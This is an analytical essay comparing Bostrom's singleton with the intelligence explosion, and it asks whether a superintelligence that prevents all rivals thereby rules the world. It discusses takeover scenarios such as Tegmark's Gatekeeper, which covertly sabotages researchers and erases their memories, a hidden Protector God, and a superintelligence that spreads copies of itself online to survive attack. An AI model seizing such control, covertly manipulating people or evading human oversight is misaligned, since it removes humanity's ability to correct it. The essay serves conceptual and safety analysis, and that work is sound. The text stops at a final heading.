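# Is a superintelligence that prevents all others a singleton? Absolute control and the intelligence explosion compared

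## The question and the words it uses

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of machine intelligence caused by machines taking over the design of better machines. These are different kinds of thing, though people who write about the long-term future of artificial intelligence often treat them as two names for one event. The difference matters most if one machine becomes far more intelligent than any human being and then prevents all others from following. Does that machine rule the world, and has a "singularity" happened?

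In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described a case close to this one. An upload, meaning a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer, becomes smarter through faster hardware and a tidier architecture. Past a certain point it can work out its own improvements, and each improved version is better at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, one upload reaches a superhuman level while everybody else stays roughly where they were. Its lead may bring it power, for example through new technologies, and it might be able to stop other people from uploading if it wants to. Bostrom writes in the next sentence that the whole future may reflect that one upload's preferences.

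In those two sentences, growth gives the upload a lead, the upload uses the lead to block its rivals, and it then gains mastery of everything. A reader could accept the growth but doubt that it produces a lead, or accept the blocking but doubt that mastery follows. Arguing about any of these steps requires terms that don't assume the answer.

### Superintelligence, self-improvement and a decisive lead

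A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This wording follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2017; first published in 2014). *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) gave an earlier definition that explicitly included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the domains. That definition left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it is made of, so networked computers or cultured brain tissue could qualify. It excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things that no individual can, they are not intellects and are very bad at many things that one person does easily, such as holding a conversation in real time.

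So a human government is not a superintelligence, however firmly it controls the world. The definition also doesn't depend on whether a superintelligence has rivals. There could be one or ten thousand, because each is compared only with humans.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. "Self" is slightly misleading, since the improved system may be a new machine while the old one runs on unchanged. The explainer site AISafety.info describes a chain in which each AI creates a smarter one until the result is superintelligence, but it treats the speed of this process as a separate question. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff, in which change is continuous even if it eventually becomes very fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for years that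 one system improving itself would cause a sudden jump, now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement begins.

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Whether a technology confers one depends on what others have. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be today. Domination may also be a much higher bar than destruction, according to the entry. A party that could wreck civilisation but would perish in the attempt does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

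An exchange in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, in the session *Superintelligence 7* led by KatjaGrace (2014), shows how high the bar is. One participant offered the example of the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after the Second World War, arguing that the United States could have struck Soviet cities, restocked, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The disagreement can't be settled, but if sole possession of the most destructive weapon in history is a doubtful case, few real leads have come close to meeting the bar.

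Having such an advantage is also different from using it. On Bostrom's account, a superintelligence that obtained one could form a singleton but would not have to. Dialogue Review, in *Superintelligent takeover*, reports that he also claims many of the things that hold people back would not hold back an artificial system. Humans, for instance, are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. He may be right about machines, but the claim only makes sense if a system can hold the advantage without ruling the world.

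### Where the words come from

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. An explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He meant human control of the machine. In this passage he did not ask whether the machine would control anyone, or how many such machines there would be.

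Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took the word "singularity" from Stan Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating pace of technology. It seemed to Vinge that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he called its essence, and described "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought such intelligence could come from a thinking computer, but also in other ways, including large networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the event a singularity because he thought our models of the world would stop working at that point.

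Five years later, in an online debate about the essay, Vinge (1998) reduced his point to two claims in *Singularity*: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim concerns who is in control. Vinge also complained that discussions of his idea tended to drift to quite different things, and they still do. "Intelligence explosion" is a narrower and safer term than "singularity". AISafety.info lists versions of "singularity" that stress accelerating technology, the feedback loop or the unknowability of strongly superhuman minds, and adds that the AI alignment community no longer uses the word much.

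"Singleton" is a set theory term for a set with only one member. Bostrom gave the word its political sense. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006), a note written in 2005, presents the definition as a write-up of informal remarks from 2002. A passage in the appendix to his *Existential Risks* (2002) fits that description. In it, Bostrom worries that competition among future minds could breed out the activities that people value, argues that the only remedy may be a world with one independent agent at the highest level of organisation, and proposes calling such an organisation a singleton.

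The word "singleton" is a few years older. In September, Bostrom (1998), *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own standards constrain it. That November, Bostrom told a mailing list that he was still looking for a really good definition, but he was already sure that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones. The September message belonged to a thread about Vinge, so at least one group of readers saw the two words together from early on.

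### Why people run them together

"Singleton" and "singularity" are easy to confuse, partly because they share a stem. A newcomer might think that "singularity" means the arrival of a singleton. A singleton is called that because there is only one of it, whereas a singularity in mathematics is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The mathematical term has nothing to do with the number of agents.

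The larger reason is that the best-known story in this literature links the intelligence explosion to the singleton. One AI system begins to improve itself, and the explosion carries it so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Its lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, which it uses to take control of the world. Because the explosion causes the singleton in this story, a reader who has only seen them presented this way may well stop distinguishing them.

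Popular definitions encourage the habit of treating singletons and intelligence explosions as one idea. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton*, by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, first gives the example of an artificial general intelligence (a machine with broad, human-like competence) that has undergone an intelligence explosion. People probably remember this part, but the entry does keep the two ideas separate. The machine *could* form a singleton, and so could a world government armed with surveillance and mind control, which needs no intelligence explosion.

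In the 2014 reading group, one participant treated a sudden takeoff and a singleton as a single idea. He objected to what he called the "FOOM - singleton theory", FOOM being slang for a sudden takeoff, on the grounds that it assumes selfish machines. Another participant distinguished the two, replying that the speed of a takeoff is largely a technical question, whereas forming a singleton means gaining and keeping ultimate power in society. The reply added that a singleton might use that power very little and entirely for the sake of others.

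### An arrangement of power and a course of growth

A singleton is an arrangement of power at a given time, while an intelligence explosion is a process of growth over time.

To check for a singleton on a given date, an investigator would list every party within reach and ask whether any of them could overthrow or thwart the one at the top. It doesn't matter how the top party got there or whether it is smarter than it was a year earlier. To check for an intelligence explosion, the investigator would compare how capable machines were at successive dates, measure how quickly the gains came, and look for evidence that the machines themselves were driving them. The investigator would not need to know who owned the machines or who gave them orders.

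Rapid growth in ability and a lopsided ranking of parties can each occur without the other. If the abilities of every party on Earth rose a thousandfold together in a year, the ranking might not change at all. A ruler whom nobody could remove could stop growth entirely by freezing all technology, and the ranking would still be as unequal as possible. Bostrom's message of November 1998 is consistent with this distinction. He treated the singularity as something that might or might not occur, and argued that several different paths could follow it, with human choices beforehand perhaps deciding among them.

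Since each condition can be present or absent, there are four combinations. The table gives one example of each.

| | Intelligence explosion | No intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A self-improving upload outruns everyone, blocks all other uploads and shapes the world to its own preferences (Bostrom) | A religious or ecological movement comes to govern the world, makes itself safe from revolt through surveillance or mind control, and halts technological progress (Bostrom) |
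| No singleton | AI-driven change becomes very fast but spreads over many parties, as Robin Hanson expects (AISafety.info) | Computer hardware levels off because nobody can automate the design work, no machine ever "wakes up", and the world's several governments carry on (Vinge) |

Hanson, an economist, debated takeoff with Yudkowsky at length. Both men expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky expected it to come from one system improving itself, while Hanson argued for a more gradual process with many contributors. Hanson's forecast belongs in the table only to the extent that AI systems improving AI systems drive the change. Vinge's example is his own sketch of what would happen if he turned out to be wrong: hardware would become very powerful, people would probably remember the period as a golden age, and progress would end. The table lists governments as surviving because nothing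 in his sketch would unite them, though he did not discuss governments there.

One question is whether preventing all other superintelligences amounts to ruling the world. A superintelligence that permanently stops every other party from reaching superintelligence does not obviously gain the final say over borders, taxes or wars. Another question is whether an intelligence explosion and a singleton can each occur without the other, or whether the worlds in the table's off-diagonal cells, which have only one of the two, would soon change into one of the other cases.

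The remaining question is whether a controller's own intelligence can be limited. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has argued for an "AI Nanny", a system with power over everyone else whose builders deliberately cap its intelligence. Such a system could keep order without an intelligence explosion, but it would have to stay ahead of everyone who wanted to overtake it without becoming more intelligent itself.

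## What a singleton is, and how far its control must reach

According to Bostrom's 2006 note, the agency at the head of a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Firms, cities and even nations can still make their own decisions, so long as none is a peer of the agency at the top.

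The phrase "absolute control" fits one part of the definition well and the other parts badly. It also leaves unclear who or what has the control.

### A world order, or the agency at the head of it

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order, an arrangement of the whole world. A few lines later, though, he says a friendly superintelligent machine could be one, provided no other entity is strong enough to endanger it or frustrate its plans. This usage is looser, since a machine is not a world order. It is usually harmless, but two things depend on it.

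Whether a machine is a singleton, like whether a company is a monopolist, depends on what rivals it has. An engineer could therefore examine every circuit of a machine and still not know whether it was a singleton. An identical machine in a world with an equally strong rival would not be one. A singleton could also lose that status without changing at all, if somebody built a competitor that it was unable to suppress.

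The other question is whose position has to be secure. Bostrom's first example is a democratic world republic. If the singleton is the republic itself, voters who throw out the government are not an internal threat to its supremacy, because elections are how the republic makes decisions. Bostrom clearly intends this, since he says that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide a singleton's goals. His second example, a world dictatorship, is harder to classify. A general who shoots the dictator and takes his place has ended the dictator's supremacy, but if the institutions of rule continue without a break, the world order may still be the same singleton with a new ruler.

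A singleton, understood as a world order, can also have a varied population. Bostrom says that it could contain an enormous number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Alex_Altair and colleagues mention the opposite extreme, a singleton that obliterates civilisation when it comes to power. The order would then consist almost entirely of the agency at the top.

### Five meanings of "absolute control"

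Saying that a ruler has absolute control might mean that nobody can remove the ruler, that the ruler's power covers every subject, that the ruler constantly interferes, that the rule will last for ever, or that it extends everywhere. These are separate claims. A prison governor, for example, interferes constantly, but only in a very small territory, and a minister can dismiss him.

**Security of position.** Here the definition does come close to absolute, because the agency must be able to prevent *any* threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside. A great power that no foreign army could defeat would still not qualify if its own people could bring it down. It makes more sense to count only threats from agents, since supremacy is a relation to other agencies and Bostrom's condition on the machine concerns other entities. Taken literally, "any threat to its existence" would also include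 an exploding star, and then hardly anything could qualify.

The definition requires control over major features of the domain, which is much less than control over everything in it. Alex_Altair and colleagues leave out "major features" and refer to effective control over the domain, which sounds broader. But they add that a singleton need not micromanage and could allow diverse forms of organisation within strict limits.

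In the reading group on Bostrom's book that KatjaGrace led, diegocaleiro suggested that a singleton could be a specialist, able to counter abrupt changes in the evolution of future minds and nothing else. Paul Christiano replied that a singleton with such limited abilities would not be very important, and that he wasn't even sure what it would mean. His doubt looks justified, because the specialist would need many of the powers of an ordinary government. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) discusses ways a singleton could steer evolution, including separate tax codes for different kinds of agents, restrictions on ownership, subsidies, and bans on creating the most dangerous types. An agency that could impose all this everywhere would already control a good deal of taxation and property.

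A singleton need not interfere much, because the two powers Bostrom names are abilities, and an agency can have an ability without using it much. His clearest example is a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice. It would enforce certain background conditions, perhaps guaranteeing security or doing some other minimal task of government, and leave the rest alone. It might encourage diversity among its inhabitants if that served its goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their powers.

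Sebastian_Hagen, another member of the reading group, described a machine that would block existential catastrophes, meaning events that would destroy humanity's future, but otherwise let human development continue normally. A fellow participant asked whether it would wage war on a secret project to build a hostile AI. Hagen thought it would not need to attack people. It could interfere with the project's hardware or, if it had a large enough lead in computing power, wait until the hostile AI existed and then contain it.

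Bostrom points out in his 2004 paper that a singleton need not prohibit novelty and experiment, because it keeps the capacity to step in later if a development turns malignant. But if it let a rival grow strong enough to resist it, it would stop being a singleton.

**Duration.** Bostrom's definition doesn't require a singleton to hold off threats to its supremacy for ever, though popular restatements sometimes add the word "permanently". He says only that a singleton, once formed, *might* be perpetually stable, and that this could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies enabled it to prevent internal challenges from emerging. The phrase "permanent control" appears in his *Superintelligence*, but it describes one scenario, in which the leading project has the opportunity to "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects", and not a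 requirement for all singletons. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes the phrase while setting out the case that a single AI will dominate.

Bostrom makes perpetual stability depend on being able to prevent internal challenges, but his definition already gives every singleton that ability, so it is unclear what better surveillance would add. His 2004 paper suggests an answer, because there he leaves the two powers out of the definition and treats assured stability as something extra. To get it, a singleton would also have to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise.

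The two texts are consistent if a singleton's ability to prevent threats is judged at a particular time. A singleton in 2100 can deal with every challenger that exists then, but by 2200 its inhabitants may have changed and invented things it can't handle, or it may have blundered or dissolved itself on purpose. The definition implies some durability, because a regime that fell after a week presumably never had the power to prevent the threat that ended it. But it doesn't say how long a singleton must last. If "permanently" were added, nobody could establish that a singleton existed without knowing the whole future.

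A singleton need not rule the universe. Bostrom allows for many singletons at once, provided that they are too far apart to affect one another. But a world government with complete control of Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. How far a singleton's control must extend therefore depends on technology. Faster ships could bring two singletons into contact, and at least one of them would then no longer be a singleton.

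Expansion creates a related difficulty, because a singleton's colonists may become its rivals. Bostrom proposes giving every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One law would require any descendants to share that desire, and another would tighten the checks on reproduction as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could also delay wide-ranging colonisation until it could ensure its own stability. Bostrom regards the problem as "at root a technical problem", a confident claim given that any guarantee of obedience might have to hold for millions of years.

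### The power to solve coordination problems

The republic, the dictatorship and the unobtrusive machine all have somebody, or something, making decisions at the top. Two of Bostrom's other examples don't.

In the first example, a moral code that requires its followers to favor other followers spreads until it is universal. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on each other well enough, joining is in the remaining outsiders' own interest. In the second, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts the shared values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense.

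Neither example clearly has the two powers in the definition. People who share a code can't use it to draw up a budget or settle a border dispute unless they have some way of deciding what it implies. Agreement about values removes many reasons for conflict, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the ability to prevent a threat. If one culture's values later changed, the others might not be able to stop it. To count as a singleton, the arrangement would need some way to deal with dissenters, even if there are none now.

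Bostrom requires the moral code to be prescriptive enough to produce effectively coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. A rule against theft that everybody obeyed would not be enough. The condition reflects what he calls the one essential property that all possible singletons share, the ability to solve global coordination problems. In such a problem, each party acts sensibly from its own point of view, but the result is one that all of them would have preferred to avoid. In an arms race, for example, each state buys weapons because the others might, and all of them end up poorer and in more danger.

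For a dictator or a dominant machine, this ability follows almost immediately from the definition of a singleton. An agency that can defeat any challenge and controls the major features of its domain can ban an arms race and enforce the ban.

A harder case is a world federation in which every member has a veto and the members never agree on anything important. It has no rivals, and perhaps nobody could overthrow it, but it couldn't end an arms race among its own members. A natural response is that such a federation is not really *one* decision-making agency. Bostrom's 2004 paper supports this reading, since he writes that a singleton is a monolith only in the trivial sense of having some mechanism or decision procedure that lets it solve internal coordination problems. So the ability to solve these problems follows from the definition, but only because the word "agency" already includes it.

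Later definitions centre on this unity. According to the EA Forum's entry on singletons, humanity would be a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent. In *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's session on the next chapter of Bostrom's book, being a singleton means being internally coordinated and having no opponents. Bostrom goes furthest in *Superintelligence* itself, where a singleton's defining characteristic is its ability to solve all major global coordination problems.

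This change of emphasis makes little difference for the dictatorship, but it decides whether the moral code counts as a singleton. It also helps settle how broad a singleton's control must be, which "major features" leaves vague. If the agency must be able to solve all major coordination problems, it needs control over whatever those problems involve, including weapons, the settlement of space and the creation of new kinds of minds. An agency that could tax everyone and redraw any border, but could not stop an arms race, would satisfy Bostrom's two examples of control and still fail his test.

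The requirement is still only an ability. A cruel or stupid singleton could leave every one of these problems unsolved.

### Singletons that are machines by definition

Some later writers start from a narrower idea of a singleton as a kind of AI. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), an article for military readers, introduces the singleton as a future artificial entity that could take over central decision-making for organisations and whole societies. Zweibelson knows that Bostrom's concept is wider, and he mentions political groups and enhanced humans as other possibilities. But he describes a singleton as able to take total control of human civilisation, or at least the part within its reach, and infers that it would directly control all security forces, including nuclear strategy. Bostrom's definition doesn't require the singleton to run those forces, as long as nobody can use them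 to overthrow it.

Treating the singleton as a type of machine leads to some odd results. Zweibelson worries about a catastrophic war between those who have a working singleton and those trying to develop one. But if the outcome of that war were in any doubt, one side would have only a very capable military AI, and nobody would yet have a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Zweibelson also thinks the main reason no government or dictator has formed a lasting singleton is that humans are not intelligent enough to make consistently good decisions. But Bostrom's definition doesn't require good decisions, and his worries about singletons would make little sense if it did.

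*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) similarly presents Bostrom's singleton as a centralised intelligence that dominates all decision-making in the world. It objects that rigid top-down control almost always breeds pressure to challenge or redistribute it, whereas robust systems in nature tend to be decentralised. This objection has some force against a machine that decides everything, but much less against an agency that leaves nearly all decisions to the world's inhabitants and reserves a few for itself. A defender would have to show that control over those few matters also breeds opposition the singleton can't contain, and organisms and ecosystems provide little evidence about a ruler with advanced surveillance.

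*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) also makes how a singleton arises part of the concept. In its "singleton scenario", an AI agent keeps improving itself until it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which the paper defines as having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by its opponents. This definition helps explain what a secure position requires, because it allows opponents to exist and act as long as nothing they try can succeed. But a scenario that starts with self-improvement excludes singletons that arise in other ways. The paper puts international treaties that hold back self-improving machines under its "multipolar" scenario, although a treaty system strong enough to bind everyone might be a singleton by Bostrom's standard.

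If a singleton has to be an AI that improved itself into power, then a singleton without an intelligence explosion is impossible by definition, whatever the evidence about governments or technology. Bostrom's broader definition leaves the question open.

### Why people want a singleton, and why they fear one

Bostrom thinks that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The main argument for a good one is that it could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could prevent arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war. It could also prevent a race to colonise space, which Robin Hanson's model predicts would use up resources that everybody might have shared. If a singleton already existed, no single state or small elite could use a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or seize enormous wealth.

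Bostrom's most distinctive argument is that a singleton could protect consciousness and leisure from evolutionary competition. Competition among future minds might favour ones that work without pause, or ones that have handed so many of their functions to specialised software that nobody conscious is left. A single country could tax such minds and subsidise the others, but it would then fall behind countries that pursued only output, because selection would now act on countries instead of individuals. A singleton would not face this problem because it has no external competitors. Independent colonies within reach would bring that competition back, which is why they matter so much to the definition.

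A bad singleton could ruin a whole civilisation. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can leave, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, ideas and technologies can arrive from elsewhere, and reformers can copy more successful societies. A bad singleton would have no outside societies to provide these remedies. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within its borders to reduce this risk. That would help against honest mistakes, but much less against a singleton that wanted to suppress that variety. His earlier *Existential Risks* describes a stable, intolerant world government that realises only a small part of the good that the future could hold.

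The distinction between having power and using it is only somewhat reassuring. A machine that hardly anyone notices could have the same abilities as the worst world tyranny. People living under such a machine would depend on its goals not changing, because by definition they could not force it to keep its interference small.

Some types of singleton would add layers of bureaucracy, and trying to impose one by force on a world with several strong powers could be disastrous. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton could also have drawbacks and dangers.

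Bostrom nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he calls the singleton hypothesis. His main evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international institutions. The trend is real, but it would look the same so far if it were going to end with three or four stable blocs. He also expects surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence to make a singleton easier to form, while wider use of cryptography could hinder one that relies on strong central control.

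## Whether preventing every other superintelligence makes one a singleton

The argument that it does has four steps.

1. To stop everyone else from reaching superintelligence, an agent must be able to detect and defeat any attempt, whoever makes it.
2. An agent that can do this can also defeat any threat to its supremacy.
3. It can also control the major features of its domain.
4. It is therefore a singleton.

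Step 4 is true by definition, because steps 2 and 3 give the agent the two powers that Bostrom requires of a singleton, but the other steps need defending.

The argument is attractive because superintelligence may be what powerful people would try hardest to get. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, describes it as a way to speed up all future military innovation and compares a nation that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If that is right, every ambitious government has a reason to want a superintelligence, and a machine that can stop them all from getting one seems able to do whatever it chooses.

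### A clean record and a real ability

Suppose the first superintelligence appears in 2040 and there is still no second one in 2060. Perhaps every attempt in those twenty years was bound to fail, or perhaps nobody tried very hard, because chips were scarce or because several governments overestimated the machine and gave up. If nobody tried very hard, the machine may lack the ability claimed for it in step 1. A singleton must be able to prevent *any* threat, so twenty years without a second superintelligence are only weak evidence of a singleton.

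A single act of destruction could also keep rivals away for a long time. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, survey ways to ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. One destructive option is a series of high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulses could wreck all unshielded electronics. Turchin and his colleagues reject such methods as impractical and morally unacceptable, and they expect the effect to be temporary, since a civilisation that recovered could build AI again. A superintelligence that survived the attack in a shielded bunker might have no rivals for decades, but it might also have no satellites, robots or telephone lines, and so no way to give anyone orders.

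Step 1 is much more plausible if "stop" means that no attempt by anyone, by any method, could succeed. A preventer that meets this demanding condition can be called robust. The world has few enough chip factories, around 200 according to Turchin and colleagues, to make them an obvious place to intervene, but existing computers may be enough to create an AI.

Some routes to superintelligence would hardly depend on new chips. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) discusses a society, borrowed from a novel by Marshall Brain, in which neural implants connect everyone who is willing to a single network. Tegmark points out that the network might become superintelligent. Its heaviest users might also upload their minds and gradually enlarge them. A preventer that watched only data centres would miss both. To be robust, it would have to watch hospitals and people's brains, including those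 of its own makers. Detection on that scale may be very difficult, but suppose that a preventer manages it.

### Bombs, coalitions and older rivals

A preventer might stop every AI project and still be vulnerable to weapons that don't depend on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome the nuclear deterrent, and its rivals would be at its mercy.

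The lower level might be enough for prevention. A preventer could wreck every superintelligence project by hacking while several countries kept nuclear submarines it could not find. It would also have to run on physical machines. Hendrycks and colleagues think that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground can take three to five times as long.

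A superintelligence might get around these problems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that it could spread copies of itself through the internet, making missiles less useful against it. They also report that some analysts worry advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and mobile launchers or building a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart these methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how people could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't show that deterrence would fail.

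A good reply in defense of step 2 is that a preventer must exist to prevent anything. If a state could destroy the preventer and then build a superintelligence, the preventer couldn't defeat every attempt, so it wouldn't be robust. Threatening to bomb the preventer unless it left the state's project alone might also be enough. A robust preventer must therefore be secure against every party that wants a superintelligence and would survive to build one.

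Some parties could threaten the preventer without building a superintelligence of their own. A government might be able to destroy it, but only in a war that also destroyed the government and everyone else. The preventer would then have blocked every rival superintelligence, yet it would have had an enemy that could end its supremacy at any time. Or a broad coalition might want to remove the preventer on principle, without wishing to replace it. The coalition would have no AI project to sabotage, and the preventer's skill at ruining such projects might be of little use against armies.

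Step 2 also overlooks any rival that is already superintelligent. Suppose that two superintelligences appear in different countries in the same month, and one of them then blocks every newcomer. The other could still thwart its plans, and Bostrom counts a machine as a singleton only if no other entity can do that. One could fairly reply that a machine with such a rival hasn't prevented *every* other superintelligence, but then a preventer must either have arrived first or be able to suppress the one that did.

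### A veto over one technology

Even if a superintelligence that prevents all others is secure, it has a veto over only one technology, which usually falls far short of general control. An agency that could stop anyone from making a particular poison could not use that power alone to set a country's income tax.

The best argument for step 3 is that an effective veto would require powers like those of a world government. Turchin and colleagues consider a United Nations agency for controlling AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They conclude that it would need much tighter and faster controls than the nuclear agency has and would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". It would need the power to use force, possibly including cyberweapons or even nuclear weapons.

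The end of that quotation matters because a government designed specifically to contain AI would govern nothing else. But an agency that can destroy a laboratory in any country, even if its government objects, has already overridden national sovereignty in one respect. Unless its weapons work only against AI, the agency could also use them to demand that a border be moved, so its veto over AI would become general control.

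Some means of prevention target AI more narrowly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI chips could require regularly renewed cryptographic authorisation and stop working without it. A preventer whose only power was holding the keys to these authorisations could halt a large AI project, but it couldn't send police to collect a tax. It would still have some leverage, because it could threaten to shut down a disobedient country's chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI chips may come to define a nation's power. That leverage would be weak against a country that hardly used AI chips.

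But a preventer with only these keys would not be robust, because it could do nothing about enlarged human minds or computers built without the locks. Prevention without rule generally faces this difficulty, since limiting the preventer's means makes it easier to believe that it has only a veto but harder to believe that it could stop every attempt.

A machine might have very broad means but no goal except preventing other superintelligences. Whether it can control taxation depends on which everyday sense of "can" is meant. An honest judge can take bribes in the sense that nothing outside her would stop her, but can't in the sense that she would never do it. If the machine's goal is permanently fixed, it is even less likely to control taxation than the judge is to take a bribe.

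Bostrom writes only about abilities, and the natural test of an ability is whether the agent would succeed if it tried. By that test, the machine can control taxation. Paul Christiano's doubt about a singleton with very limited abilities doesn't apply here, because a superintelligence outdoes humans in virtually all domains, presumably including public administration. The machine has the skill and, if it is robust and secure, probably the means, but it lacks the goal. Still, it is odd to say that an agent controls taxation if it would never consider a tax. A government that has decided to leave taxes alone might change its mind if people petitioned it, but this machine would ignore them.

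### The Gatekeeper

Tegmark's Gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Its makers build in this goal so that it persists as the machine improves itself to a superhuman level. The machine then uses the least intrusive surveillance available to watch for attempts to create a rival.

The Gatekeeper escalates only as far as it must. It may begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination and the avoidance of superintelligence. If some researchers continue, it tries to discourage them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work. The sabotage may be almost impossible to notice. Tegmark's example is nanotechnology that erases the researchers' progress from their computers and memories.

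The Gatekeeper intervenes only to prevent another superintelligence and leaves everything else to humans. They have helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people have merged with machines. Tegmark presents the Gatekeeper as a way to keep people in charge of an egalitarian society that might otherwise end up creating superintelligence. It would not stop them from causing great suffering or going extinct.

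If a singleton is defined by what it is able to do, the Gatekeeper is one. Tegmark gives it virtually unlimited access to technology, and a machine that can edit any researcher's memory could also edit a finance minister's or a general's. Nobody could overthrow it or stop it from redrawing national borders. Humans run their society only because the Gatekeeper's goal happens not to concern most of what they do.

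If an agent must actually exercise control over the world to be a singleton, the Gatekeeper isn't one. Human institutions still set taxes, allocate land and decide whether to fight wars. If there are several independent countries, the world remains multipolar in every respect except the development of superintelligence. Blocking that one line of technology doesn't amount to governing the world, even though the loss could be serious. Tegmark imagines critics complaining that technological progress would be halted forever and that humanity might never leave the Solar System.

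The ability definition seems better. It is the one Bostrom gives, and it doesn't imply that a dictator stops being supreme whenever he neglects his work. It also captures why a singleton is dangerous, which is that nobody has any remedy if it behaves badly. Whether a singleton exercises its control matters more to anyone who hopes it will end arms races. The Gatekeeper could end an arms race in conventional weapons but would not intervene, so its subjects bear the risk of living under a singleton and get very few of the benefits.

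### The Benevolent Dictator and the Protector God

Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator is a singleton on either definition. This superintelligence openly runs society to promote its model of human flourishing. It divides the Earth into sectors for people with different tastes, including gaming, wildlife and several religious sectors. Everywhere, it forbids people to harm others, make weapons or try to create a rival superintelligence. Everyone wears a device through which it can watch, sedate or kill them. It carries out all punishments itself and controls the population size.

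The ban on rival superintelligences is a small part of the Dictator's control. If the Dictator lifted it, perhaps because it no longer considered competitors a threat, its subjects would notice little difference in their daily lives. The Gatekeeper's only function is to enforce the same ban.

The Protector God maximises human happiness through interventions that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. Tegmark imagines that in the 1930s it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke, and that it could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way people would put down to luck. It might also give people ideas for useful inventions in their sleep. He considers it similar to Goertzel's AI Nanny, apart from the hiding.

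The Protector God therefore exercises control over major features of the world, and the exercise definition probably counts it as a singleton. It lets people make most of their own decisions, so someone who thinks a singleton must openly control taxes and borders might disagree. An observer could easily confuse it with the Gatekeeper, because both are nearly invisible and leave human governments in place, but they differ in how many things they are prepared to change.

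Tegmark suggests that the Protector God may limit human technological progress so that its own technology stays far enough ahead to remain hidden. Its only reason for stopping people from building a superintelligence might then be that a second one would discover the first.

### When two superintelligences block a third

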